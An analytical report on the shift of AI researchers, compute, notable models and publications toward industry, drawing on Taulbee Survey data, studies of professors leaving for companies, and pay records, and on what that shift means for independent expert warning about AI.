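# The growth of industry's share of AI researchers, computing power and publications, and what it means for independent warning

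## What is being counted and why it matters who employs the experts

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has long taken place in both universities and companies. Since the 2010s the balance has shifted towards industry, which here means for-profit companies and their research laboratories. By 2026 some writers on science treated the outcome as settled. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, states without qualification that industry dominates frontier research in generative AI.

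Industry's share of AI can mean its share of researchers, of spending, or of compute, the processing power used to train and run models. It can also mean its share of the leading models, of published papers, or of the records on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that developers use to compare models. Industry's share differs widely between these measures. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from a Stanford University institute, companies on their own built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%. "Notable" means that the research organisation Epoch AI picked the model for its hand-curated database, for example because it advanced the state of the art. In the same survey, industry accounts for only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, against 68.1% for academia.

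Who employs the experts matters because outsiders can act on a danger only if someone who understands it tells them. Legislators and the public cannot judge an AI system for themselves, just as they could not judge a nuclear weapon in 1945, when atomic scientists explained it to them. The people who explain AI increasingly come from companies. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses testifying on AI rose from 13% in 2017 to 37% in 2025, while academia's fell to 15%. A company witness may be honest and very well informed, but cannot serve as an outside check on the company.

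### The argument of Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson

*The growing influence of industry in AI research*, published in *Science* in March 2023 by Nur Ahmed and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Muntasir Wahed of Virginia Tech, is the most cited statement of the claim. It divides the evidence into inputs (computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers) and outputs (papers at leading conferences, the largest models and benchmark records). Industry gained on both in the paper's data, which run to the early 2020s. The paper attributes the gain in outputs to the gain in inputs, because companies outspend governments and universities and the money buys the chips and people that produce the results. Thompson told MIT Sloan, the university's business school, that the rising cost of research was pricing academics out.

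Trends that rise together do not establish such a chain of causes. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), an earlier paper by two of the same three authors, tried to test part of it using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It compared publication before and after 2012, when a model trained on graphics chips won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and turned the field towards deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large datasets. Ahmed and Wahed used conferences outside AI, which deep learning had barely affected, to estimate how much each group would have published at AI conferences without the change. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than that estimate. The world's 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more, while universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. So the "compute divide", as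 Ahmed and Wahed call it, exists within academia as well as between academia and industry. The evidence that compute caused the gap is weaker, because the events of 2012 also made AI more valuable commercially, which would have drawn firms in whatever the chips cost.

The 2023 article credits companies with better products and with free tools that universities use widely. Its concern is with motive rather than company research as such. Companies choose profitable topics, which often but not always serve the public. If every leading model came from a company, there would be no public-minded alternative when profit and the public interest conflict. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that AI, unlike other fields, has no boundary that would let universities keep to basic research and leave applications to companies. Whoever leads in applied work therefore also steers the basic work. For example,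 Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. It was an advance in basic research, and companies built it into their own models almost at once.

Another reply is regulation, with companies building the systems and outsiders inspecting them. The three researchers cite a precedent, the 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, documented gender and racial bias in commercial face recognition. But an inspector needs either access to the company's system or the means to build a comparable one. The three researchers argue that a small university model may be a poor substitute, because some useful abilities seem to emerge only in particularly large models, and some faults, such as toxic language and stereotyping, seem to grow with size.

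They therefore conclude that the goal should be for universities to have enough capability to audit or monitor company models, or to produce alternatives designed with the public interest in mind, rather than to have academia do any particular share of research. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, a longer version of the argument, describes academia as a "publicly-minded counterweight" and concedes that society does not need one where industry's goals match its own.

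That conclusion depends on whether academia has enough resources, but most of the article's evidence consists of shares and ratios. If the field grows tenfold while academia's share halves, academia ends up with five times what it had, which may or may not be enough. An auditor with good access to a finished model can also do a lot with modest compute, while a university that wants to train a rival model needs something close to a company's budget. A falling academic share of compute is therefore strong evidence that universities cannot build alternatives, but much weaker evidence that they cannot audit, since auditing depends more on whether the company gives them access.

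### Stock and flow

Counts of people also need to distinguish flow from stock. Flow is the number of people who enter a sector in a given year, such as new doctorates taking company jobs. Stock is the number who work there at a given time. In an invented example, industry and universities each start with 5,000 AI researchers, and 200 people a year leave each sector for good. Every year 1,000 new doctorates find jobs. Industry hires 800 of them in the first year, 700 in the second and 600 in the third, and universities hire the rest.

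| End of year | New doctorates hired by industry | Industry stock | University stock | Industry's share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 800 | 5,600 | 5,000 | 52.8% |
| 2 | 700 | 6,100 | 5,100 | 54.5% |
| 3 | 600 | 6,500 | 5,300 | 55.1% |

Industry's yearly intake has dropped by a quarter, so a newspaper could truthfully report that new doctorates are returning to the universities. Yet industry employs 1,500 more researchers than it did at the start, and a larger share of the total. If it hired 500 in the fourth year, its share would fall to 54.8% while its headcount kept growing. The headcount would shrink only if hiring fell below the 200 departures.

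Both numbers help show who can give a warning. The stock shows where experienced researchers work now, and the flow shows where the most recently trained are going. Because the field's methods change so fast, these newer researchers may hold a larger share of current knowledge than their share of the workforce. Yearly counts of papers and models are also flows, which is one reason they can change faster than the workforce that produces them.

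### Sorting people and papers into sectors

Most studies infer a researcher's sector from affiliation, the employer or institution that an author lists on a paper. Software then matches the names of these organisations against lists. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) used a registry of research organisations and also searched affiliations for words such as "university" and "college". It recorded where authors worked at the time of each paper, so a researcher who moves from a university to a company is counted under industry on later papers.

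Such matching loses data and makes mistakes. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) discarded large portions of its dataset because the matches were inconclusive. Young companies are probably harder to match than old universities, in which case these losses understate industry's share. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) used language models to do the sorting instead. The three models it tried were right 86% to 91% of the time on 100 hand-checked records, and the errors led to a second pass based on email addresses. An error rate of around 10% is a concern because industry's share of all AI publications is also only about 10%.

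Better matching cannot settle how to classify papers with authors from both sectors. One of Maganur and Kejriwal's examples is an article on socially responsible algorithms by Lu Cheng and Huan Liu of Arizona State University and Kush Varshney of IBM Research. It could count as an industry, mixed or academic paper, depending on the classification rule.

*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a study of research on language processing, would count the article as industry research, on the grounds that a team with even one company author probably has access to the company's resources. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's main series on papers also counts every paper with at least one industry co-author. Maganur and Kejriwal label the article "mixed". A study that classifies papers by first author would assign it to academia, because Cheng is listed first. In *Field-normalized citation impact indicators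 and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, Waltman and van Eck (2015) describe fractional counting, which avoids the choice by giving each author an equal share of the paper. Industry then gets one third of the article and academia two thirds.

The any-author rule gives industry the largest share, and that share rises as author lists grow longer, even if companies employ no larger a proportion of authors. Suppose one author in ten works for a company and teams form at random. Then 27% of three-author papers have a company author, and 47% of six-author papers do. Maganur and Kejriwal found collaboration between the sectors well below the random level in every major subfield, so the true effect is smaller, but in the same direction. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that other definitions of an industry paper gave substantially similar results, so the rise they describe probably does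 not depend on their choice of rule.

The rule hardly matters for models. Epoch AI labels a model a collaboration when at least 30% of its authors come from each side. Only five of the 95 notable models of 2025 were collaborations, and counting all five as industry models would raise industry's share from 91.6% to 96.8%.

Affiliation also doesn't show who funds an author. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* points out that an author with a university address may depend on company grants, so its own count is a lower bound on industry's presence. The *Science* article, which is critical of industry's dominance, has only academic affiliations, but the acknowledgements to the Brookings version disclose that MIT's FutureTech project has grants from Accenture, Microsoft and IBM, alongside public and philanthropic funders.

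### Four conditions for an independent expert community

Experts with university posts are not necessarily independent, and even those who are may lack the knowledge or access they need to be useful. In this report, "independent expert community" means a group of experts with current technical knowledge, access to the facts, freedom to speak, and an income that does not depend on the developers they judge. These four conditions are a working test devised for this report, not an established definition.

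Experts who give warnings need current technical knowledge, because a warning that gets the technology wrong is easy to dismiss and may lead regulators to address the wrong problem. Much of the know-how in deep learning is still not written down, as Brookings notes, and is held by the scientists who run the experiments, so people who stop running them fall behind.

Outside experts need access to the facts about a particular system, because knowing how such systems work in general does not tell them what that one does. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI warns that this opacity limits outsiders' ability to audit development and validate safety claims. Outsiders can still test some models, since developers offered 45 of the 95 through an interface that accepts queries from other people's programs. Buolamwini and Gebru tested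 commercial face recognition from outside in much the same way. Outsiders can use queries to learn how a released product behaves, but not what its maker has learned about it or about unreleased models.

People often have either the freedom to speak about an AI system or the access needed to investigate it, but not both. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) observes that formal academic freedom may coexist with a "material inability" to investigate these systems. A company employee may know exactly what is wrong but owe the employer silence. In either case, legislators learn nothing from the expert about what is wrong.

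People who are legally free to speak may still hold back when their salary, shares or research grant comes from the company concerned. Listeners know this, so they give less weight to both silence and reassurance from such people. A developer whose model really is safe therefore also needs someone outside to confirm it. The degree of dependence varies. Researchers at MIT criticised industry's dominance despite receiving company grants, but those grants came from several firms and the researchers also had public money. A laboratory with a single corporate sponsor would have more to lose.

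The test requires a community because one expert who meets all four conditions can still be mistaken, and people outside the field cannot tell. They have more reason to trust the experts' conclusions when several such experts have checked one another's work.

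## Where new AI doctorates take jobs

Most published figures on where newly trained AI researchers find work come from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association, a North American membership body, has run every year since 1974. Each autumn the association asks university departments in the United States and Canada about the students who earned doctorates in computer science, computer engineering or information in the year to June. The departments report each graduate's specialty and first job. A figure for 2024 therefore describes people who finished between July 2023 and June 2024.

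### What the Taulbee Survey counts and misses

Departments fill in the forms for the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey, and they often do not know where their graduates went. *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) counted 2,352 new doctorates across all of computing, but departments could not report a job for 641 of them or a specialty for 545. Many departments do not reply. The response rate fell from 83% in 2004 to 64% in 2020 and 50% in 2024. It rose to 62% in *Taulbee Survey 2025*, released in 2026, but only because the association had invited 226 departments instead of 314. The number of replies fell from 157 to 141.

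The survey also misses people who do AI research for a doctorate in another department, such as statistics. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) uses a broad definition of computing and reports that US universities awarded more than 3,900 doctorates in 2023. The Taulbee total for the same academic year was 2,173, including Canada. Because the survey's coverage is partial and changes from year to year, it is a better guide to shares than to absolute numbers.

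"AI" here means the survey's category "artificial intelligence/machine learning". Robotics and computer vision overlap heavily with it but share a separate category. Adding that category's 2024 graduates would raise industry's share only from 65.2% to 65.7%.

The "industry" category is very broad. A graduate who joins a bank counts the same as one who joins OpenAI, and the published tables don't list employers. Industry's share therefore overstates how many new doctorates join the developers of the most advanced models.

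### The rise to 2022 and the fall since

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that 21% of new AI doctorates went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Stanford HAI publishes yearly counts starting in 2010, also taken from the Taulbee Survey. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* notes that this series covers only graduates who specialised in AI, came from a department that responded, and found work in industry, academia or government. The table gives selected years, with industry's share calculated from the counts.

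| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49.4% |
| 2012 | 101 | 47 | 6 | 65.6% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 62.6% |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 72.3% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 69.9% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77.3% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 71.6% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65.2% |

Industry's share had more than doubled by 2010, and in 2012 it was about the same as in 2024. The class of 2012 had graduated by June, a few months before the ImageNet result that turned the field towards deep learning. The high cost of training large neural networks can hardly explain why those graduates chose companies, although it may explain why the share stayed high afterwards.

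Single-year figures are unreliable because the numbers are small. Industry's share was 48% in 2011, 66% in 2012 and 56% in 2013. Three-year averages are steadier: 55% for 2010–12, 60% for 2013–15, 67% for 2016–18, 70% for 2019–21 and 71% for 2022–24. On these averages, the share rose through the 2010s and then levelled off, as the 2022 peak and the later fall roughly cancelled out.

The fall in industry's share is probably real. With about 400 graduates a year, chance differences in individual choices would seldom move the share by more than four or five points, and it fell by twelve points in two years. Missing answers for 2024 cannot explain the fall either. Departments did not know the jobs of 48 of that year's 545 AI graduates. If graduates who went abroad are included, industry's share would be 68% if all 48 had joined companies and 59% if all had gone to universities.

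### Two percentages for the same 288 people

Stanford HAI gives two figures for industry's share of new AI doctorates in 2024, 65% in the text and 62.75% in a chart. Both are based on the same 288 people hired by companies. Universities hired 145 and governments nine, for a total of 442, and 288 is 65.2% of that total.

Siek and Batten list another 17 graduates outside the three sectors, with eight self-employed, five unemployed and four "other". Including them brings the total to 459, and 288 divided by 459 is 62.75%.

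The 2022 peak of 77% is 280 out of 362, and the 362 again includes only people who found jobs in the three sectors. The peak is therefore comparable with the 65%, which gives a fall of 12 points. Comparing it with the 62.75%, which has a different denominator, would show a fall of nearly 15 points. Either denominator is reasonable if it is used for both years.

### Whether the fall disproves a brain drain

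Stanford HAI writes that the recent figures challenge the story of a "brain drain" from academia, because the number of new AI doctorates in academic jobs rose from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024. It slightly overstates the change in two places. It says that all the growth in new AI doctorates went to academia, but 66 of the 80 additional graduates did. It also says that academia's share of the jobs nearly doubled, but the share rose by half, from 22% to 33%, while the number nearly doubled.

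Universities made this gain while industry hiring also rose slightly, from 280 new AI doctorates in 2022 to 288 in 2024, the most in any year of the series. Industry still hired two for every one who went to a university. The counts cover only new doctorates, so they don't show whether established professors are leaving.

Of the 145 graduates who took academic jobs, 62 took postdoctoral posts, which are temporary research jobs that usually last a few years. Another 38 took tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship, in departments that award doctorates. Those departments also hired 21 as research staff and 15 as teachers. The remaining nine went to computing departments without doctoral programmes. These categories are imprecise because the Computing Research Association did not give departments formal definitions of faculty roles until 2025.

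Postdocs count as academic jobs, and they make up 43% of the total. Many postdocs later move to companies, so the survey counts some people as academics when they have only delayed choosing between academia and industry. If postdocs in both sectors are excluded, industry's share in 2024 is 76%. This figure is not comparable with the 2022 peak, which includes postdocs.

The difference between a tenure-track post and a postdoc matters for independent warning. A tenured professor is hard to fire for saying something unwelcome, but a postdoc needs another job within a few years, and that job may well be at a company. Only 38 of the graduates took tenure-track posts, while 213 took research jobs in companies, more than five times as many.

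A second survey, the US National Science Foundation's Survey of Earned Doctorates, helps to show whether postdocs account for the academic gain. Graduates themselves report their plans, and more than 90% respond, but the survey covers all of computer and information science rather than AI alone. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*, 19.6% of the 2024 graduates had a definite postdoc, up from 16.0% in the 2023 edition. Among those with other definite jobs, academia's share rose from 22.3% to 30.3%, while industry's fell from 69.5% to 63.0%.

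That is roughly 115 more graduates in postdocs and 105 more in other academic jobs, including about 60 on the tenure track. Companies hired about 75 fewer. In computing as a whole, postdocs therefore made up about half of the academic gain, and much of the rest was in potentially long-term jobs. If AI followed the same pattern, the shift towards universities was real, but about half as large as the headline numbers suggest.

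### Hiring cycles and visas

2022 is a poor starting point for a comparison. Many universities froze hiring in 2020 and 2021 because they were unsure of their funding, while technology companies expanded quickly. Some graduates who would otherwise have become academics may have gone to companies. The National Academies conclude that it is hard to draw strong conclusions from employment data on computing doctorates for 2021 to 2023. Industry's share of AI doctorates fell by seven points when measured from 2019, before the pandemic, compared with twelve points when measured from 2022.

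Weaker demand from companies may also have played a part. In the National Science Foundation's data, the share of computing doctorates with a definite job other than a postdoc fell from 62.0% in 2023 to 56.5% in 2024, and the share still looking rose from 20.2% to 22.0%. AI graduates seem to have fared better, since companies hired slightly more of them than before. But the supply of AI doctorates grew faster than company hiring, and universities took most of the difference. Some of these graduates probably wanted to be academics and found that posts had reopened. Others may have settled for a university because no company made them an offer, and neither survey separates the two groups.

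Immigration rules also push graduates toward universities. Stanford HAI reports that 55% of the people who earned US doctorates in AI software fields in 2024 were not US residents. The National Academies note that foreign doctoral graduates have trouble getting work visas for jobs in industry. Universities are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, the main permit for skilled foreign workers, so a university job can be the safer choice. But the cap already existed in 2022, so visas could explain a change since then only if they had become harder to get or companies had become less willing to apply for them.

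The counts rose partly because more departments reported their data. Siek and Batten had doctoral data from 125 US computer science departments in 2024, up from 115 the year before. The added departments would raise the number of graduates counted in both sectors but would affect the split between them much less.

### The rebound in 2025

The association has since changed how it measures trends. Earlier reports compared all the departments that replied in one year with all those that replied in the next, so the results could shift because different departments had answered. *Taulbee Survey 2025* follows a fixed cohort of 63 departments that supplied their doctoral figures every year from 2020 to 2025. Large departments are overrepresented in the cohort, where 24% have more than 100 staff, compared with 15% of all the departments that replied.

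The next table shows what share of all computing doctorates whose jobs are known went into industry. The cohort figures come from the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, a chapter of the same report. The older figures come from Hazenbush (2024), in *CRA Update*, and from Siek and Batten.

| Year | All departments that replied | Fixed cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 60.4% |
| 2022 | 62.5% | 63.1% |
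| 2023 | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| 2024 | 54.3% | 54.8% |
| 2025 | 61.7% | 61.4% |

The two columns agree closely, although their definitions differ slightly because the cohort series and the 2025 figure cover only doctorates from US departments. In both columns, industry's share fell by about eight points between 2022 and 2024, so a change in which departments answered did not cause the fall.

Most of that fall was reversed in 2025. Academia's share of the cohort dropped from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025, and industry's share ended one point above its 2020 level. The reversal is also evidence against visas as the main cause of the earlier shift, unless they became easier to get in 2025. A temporary dip in company hiring is a better explanation.

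No published figures show whether AI doctorates followed. The earlier AI figures came from a table in the Computing Research Association's 2024 report that crossed each specialty with each type of job. The 2025 report lists specialties and jobs separately, so it no longer shows where the AI graduates went. A rebound towards industry in 2025 is likely, because AI moved in the same direction as the rest of computing from 2022 to 2024, and by more. For now, Stanford HAI's remark about the brain drain rests on data that stop just before the wider trend reversed.

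Universities entered 2025 with limited capacity to hire more graduates. In the departments that report consistently, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% and of full professors by 5.4%, according to the Computing Research Association. But the departments that replied expect to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors the following year. New enrolments in computer science doctorates fell by 15% in 2025, which will mean fewer graduates for both universities and industry in the early 2030s.

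### What AI doctorates want

An older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that many new AI doctorates are open to academic work, so more university posts might help keep them in universities. The survey covered 254 people who had recently earned AI doctorates at top-ranking US universities. When asked about future jobs, 75% said they would consider academia, 68% a large company and 31% government. On finishing their degrees, 80% had planned on a career in US academia and 60% in the US private sector. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

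Between 64% and 70% of respondents called opportunities for growth, professional culture, technical challenge and ownership of their research extremely important. They rated government below academia and companies on all four. That ranking fits Stanford HAI's counts, which show governments hiring only nine new AI doctorates in 2024, up from two in 2021. International graduates were more often concerned about salary and immigration, while US citizens more often mentioned family, location and the chance to do some social good.

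People who are willing to consider a job may not take it, and graduates of top universities have better academic prospects than most. Still, the gap between these answers and the 65% who joined companies in 2024 suggests that the number and terms of university posts keep more people out of academia than a dislike of academic life does. The same may be true of government posts, although the work itself would also have to become more attractive.

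### Outside North America

No comparable series exists for the rest of the world. Stanford HAI found no dataset that counts AI or computer science degrees in a standard way across all countries. The nearest substitute, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ends in 2023 and leaves out China, India and much of Africa. It also counts degrees rather than jobs, so it cannot show industry's share even for the countries it includes.

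The Canadian evidence is weak. Only eight of the 19 departments invited in 2025 replied. Of the 74 doctorates whose jobs the departments knew, 46 (62%) had gone to companies, close to the US figure. The departments could not say where another 66 had gone.

Few graduates leave North America. Among people who earned US computing doctorates in 2025 and whose location is known, about 93% stayed in the country, while 23 went to China and 20 to the European Union. Departments knew the jobs of only 22 of the 2024 AI graduates who had gone abroad. Thirteen had joined universities and nine had joined companies, whereas more of those who stayed joined companies than universities. But 22 people are too few to show how other countries' own AI doctorates divide between the two.

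## Professors and researchers who move to companies

Figures on first jobs leave out people who already work at universities. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, published in the *Journal of Finance*, Gofman and Jin (2024) identified 211 AI professors at North American universities who moved to companies between 2004 and 2018. They describe these departures as an unprecedented brain drain.

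### Counting the professors who left

No public register records such moves, so Gofman and Jin (2022) built their own from LinkedIn. According to a manuscript of their article, they searched Google for LinkedIn profiles that combined "professor" with terms such as "machine learning". They also looked up 7,650 people who had reviewed papers or sat on committees for the three largest AI conferences. These searches produced 14,532 profiles. The economists then removed people who had never held a tenured or tenure-track post and checked the remaining 4,086 profiles for a company job or a start-up.

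Of the 211 professors who made such a move, 149 joined a company and 62 founded one. While 141 gave up their university posts, the other 70, a third of the total, kept theirs and added a company role. About two thirds of the 211 had tenure.

The search found an average of 71% of the AI professors at four universities that Gofman and Jin examined closely. If the professors it missed left at the same rate as the others, the total number of departures would be nearly 300. But they probably left less often, since people who take company jobs have more reason to keep a LinkedIn profile.

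The number of professors leaving for companies each year rose from one in 2004 to 40 in both 2017 and 2018. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, which uses slightly different data, gives 42 for 2018 and 33 for 2019. Of the 33 who left in 2019, 28 had tenure.

According to MIT Sloan's summary of the 2023 *Science* article, companies' hiring of AI faculty has risen eightfold since 2006, while the number of research faculty in universities has stayed roughly flat. The article plots an index without giving counts, but an eightfold rise that ends near 40 a year, as in the counts above, must start near five. Metz (2019), reporting on an early version of Gofman and Jin's study for the *New York Times*, gives 26 departures from 2004 to 2009, or about four a year. That base is so small that three more departures in 2006 would have made the rise fivefold instead of eightfold. The series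 also ends in 2018, just before departures fell.

Comparing departures with a flat number of faculty mixes a yearly count with a total. Gofman and Jin's main sample covers 84 universities with an average of seven AI professors each, or about 590 in total. Forty departures in a year would be about 7% of them, or about 4.5% if a third were partial and only full departures were counted. Universities would struggle to replace that many senior people every year, but most of the professors remained.

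Carnegie Mellon University lost the most professors, 16, all of them tenured. The University of Washington lost 12, and the University of California, Berkeley came third. The AI Index's earlier data put the Georgia Institute of Technology second with 14, so the order below Carnegie Mellon is uncertain. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of the professors, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Those 50 are a third of the professors who took company jobs. Others went to smaller firms or to banks such as JP Morgan, where they would be no closer to the most advanced models than at a university.

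### The effect on students' start-ups

Gofman and Jin also studied what happens to the students whom these professors would have taught. They counted the graduates who went on to found AI companies, and identified 504 who graduated between 2010 and 2018. For each graduating class, they calculated what share of the university's AI professors had left in the preceding years. They then compared universities within the same graduation year, allowing for lasting differences between universities and for changes in department rankings.

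Nearly 5% fewer graduates founded AI companies when their university's departure rate for tenured professors, measured four to six years before graduation, was one standard deviation higher. That is a small difference, equal to about 1.2% of a university's AI professors leaving per year over three years. The companies these graduates did found raised about 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less on average.

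An older, larger estimate of the fall in founders, 13%, still circulates. It appears in a workshop summary in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), and Metz reported it too. That estimate came from a sample of 363 founders, and the estimate from a later, larger sample is less than half as big. Both percentages represent few people, because the average university in the study produced only two AI founders every three years.

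Professors choose when to leave, so a university's decline might cause both the departures and the missing start-ups. Gofman and Jin test several versions of this idea:

- A slump in the local economy should hurt founders who stay in town the most. But 87% of the founders set up in another city, and departures affected them more than those who stayed.
- Trouble across a whole university should also reduce other software start-ups. Among 1,531 founders of such companies, departures made no measurable difference.
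- The best students might have enrolled elsewhere. The study traced 424 winners of prestigious doctoral fellowships in AI and found no drop in their numbers at universities that had lost professors.
- Professors might have hired their own students, who then had no need to start companies. In that case recent departures should matter most, yet the effect was strongest for professors who had left before the students arrived.

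Gofman and Jin conclude that the students learned less. As evidence, they report that the effect was concentrated in departures of tenured professors, professors who worked on deep learning, and professors at the ten top-ranked computer science departments. It was also clearer for students with master's degrees and doctorates than for those with only a bachelor's degree. Their tests do not rule out a problem confined to a university's AI group, such as a lost grant or a quarrel, which could drive professors out and weaken teaching without affecting other software start-ups.

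Start-ups are an indirect measure of expertise, and founders are not usually independent critics. But if professors' departures do reduce what students learn, a university loses some future experts as well as the professor.

### The workforce in US employment records

Professors are a small part of the research workforce. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a University of Chicago working paper by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), covers far more of it. The paper matches authors in a large database of academic papers to confidential US Census Bureau records of who works for which employer and for what pay, and follows 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. Unlike studies based on affiliation, it can still track people after they stop publishing.

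Industry employed 68% of these researchers in 2019, up from 48% in 2001, according to the summary by the university's Becker Friedman Institute (BFI). The working paper's appendix gives rounded headcounts for each half-decade, with people who changed sector during that period counted in both sectors.

| Half-decade | AI researchers outside universities | AI researchers at universities |
|---|---|---|
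| 2000 | 3,500 | 3,800 |
| 2005 | 6,900 | 6,000 |
| 2010 | 12,000 | 8,200 |
| 2015 | 20,000 | 11,000 |
| 2020 | 22,500 | 12,000 |

The number of AI researchers at universities tripled even as universities' share of all AI researchers fell. Many more university researchers could therefore, in principle, judge AI systems in 2020 than in 2000, although there was also more AI to judge.

The study's definitions probably inflate industry's share of researchers. "Industry" means any employer other than a university, college or business school, so it includes hospitals and nonprofit laboratories. Health care was one of the main destinations for leavers over 45. The study also counts anyone who has ever published a paper as a researcher, so the 68% includes people who wrote a few papers as students and now do other work. In the same data, industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, while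 its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%.

The share of university AI researchers who moved to companies each year rose from 2.2% in 2010 to 3.4% in 2021. Among researchers under 40 it rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, and among older researchers from 0.8% to 1.1%.

A rate of 3.4% among 12,000 people would mean about 400 moves a year, ten times the number of professors that Gofman and Jin counted at the peak. The figure is higher mainly because Akcigit and colleagues include doctoral students and part-time teachers who have published and receive a university wage. Many of the young people who left were probably new PhDs taking a first job, whom the Taulbee Survey also counts. The rate for people over 40, about one in 90 a year, is a better guide to how often established academics left.

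Young researchers who left universities increasingly chose large, old firms, which the study defines as those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Between 2017 and 2021, the share of young university researchers moving to such firms each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues connect the change with the arrival of the transformer in 2017, which gave an advantage to companies with a lot of data and computing power.

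Part of the jump may come from how old firms are defined. Google was founded in 1998, so it would have turned 20 and entered the category in 2018, just as the rate rose. Facebook, founded in 2004, would have remained outside it. The exact timing is therefore less certain than the broader conclusion that most young researchers who left did not go to small start-ups.

### The pay gap

The same records give the first direct measure of what researchers earn in each sector. All amounts are in 2015 dollars.

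| Position in the pay distribution | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside universities, top 1% | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Universities, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Outside universities, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Universities, top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 |

These figures are the thresholds for entering each group, not averages, so one in a hundred researchers outside universities earned more than about $1.94 million in 2021. The gap between the two top-1% thresholds grew by about 400%, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, compared with 75% for scientists in all fields over the same period. The records include company shares once they have vested but leave out unexercised options and later gains in share prices, so they understate the highest incomes.

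Ordinary researchers face a much smaller gap. In the decade to 2021, men earned an average of about $158,000 outside universities and $93,000 inside them, though doctoral students' low wages pull the university average down. People who left for industry ended up earning 63% more than academics who had moved from one university to another. Among scientists in general, the difference was 23%.

The million-dollar gap therefore concerns only about 225 people, one per cent of 22,500, but they probably include many of the researchers whom both companies and universities most want. Gofman and Jin note that OpenAI paid the researcher Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still a nonprofit. More recently, Nature's *Why sky high pay for AI researchers is bad for the future* mentioned a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. No university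 could match that offer, though one reported case doesn't establish a trend.

Some professors earn money from companies without leaving their universities. The share of university AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–16 to 11.5% in 2017–21, and the share of earnings from such jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Both figures barely changed for scientists in general. The true figures are higher because the records omit consulting fees paid to contractors. A university affiliation is a slightly less reliable sign of financial independence in AI than it used to be, though nearly nine in ten researchers had no second job on record.

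### What researchers publish after they move

Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities for at least four years with people who moved from one university to another between 2004 and 2018, matching the two groups on field, age and year of move. Three years after the move, those who had left were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than would be expected from the comparison group. They were also 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year, from a starting level of 65%.

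Patents rose by 530%, but from only 0.06 a year, so a typical researcher who moved went from one patent about every 16 years to one every two and a half to three years. Their papers fell from about 2.1 a year to 0.7. Most of the lost papers had no patent in their place, and whatever knowledge replaced them stayed inside the company or went into products.

The two groups' output had followed similar paths before the move, which suggests that those who left were not already giving up on publishing. But people who care less about publishing may be more likely to accept company jobs, so the figures do not show what would happen to a professor picked at random.

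*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) reports that young and highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to move to industry. After they move, their papers tend to be less novel and have less impact. The study uses data from OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, so it covers only what companies let these researchers publish, and they may be just as inventive as before. Either way, some of the most promising researchers now share less of what they know with outsiders.

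Young researchers leave universities far more often than older ones, but most have never been professors. When companies do hire professors, they tend to hire established ones, sometimes to run a laboratory. This is consistent with Gofman and Jin's finding that two thirds of departing professors had tenure.

### Joint posts, returns and new companies

Moves from companies back to universities are harder to count. Akcigit and colleagues report that about 70% of those who left for industry were still there five years later. At most, the remaining 30% returned to US universities, but some of them may have moved abroad, become self-employed or stopped working. Google told Metz that many professors had worked there and then gone back to their universities, but gave no number. Neither source separates professors returning to permanent posts from younger people returning to temporary ones.

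The published data series also end early, in 2019 for professors and 2021 for the wider workforce, so they don't cover the boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when companies had more reason to hire and universities had less to offer. Industry's hiring of new computing doctorates rebounded in 2025, which suggests that demand was strong, but those figures don't include professors.

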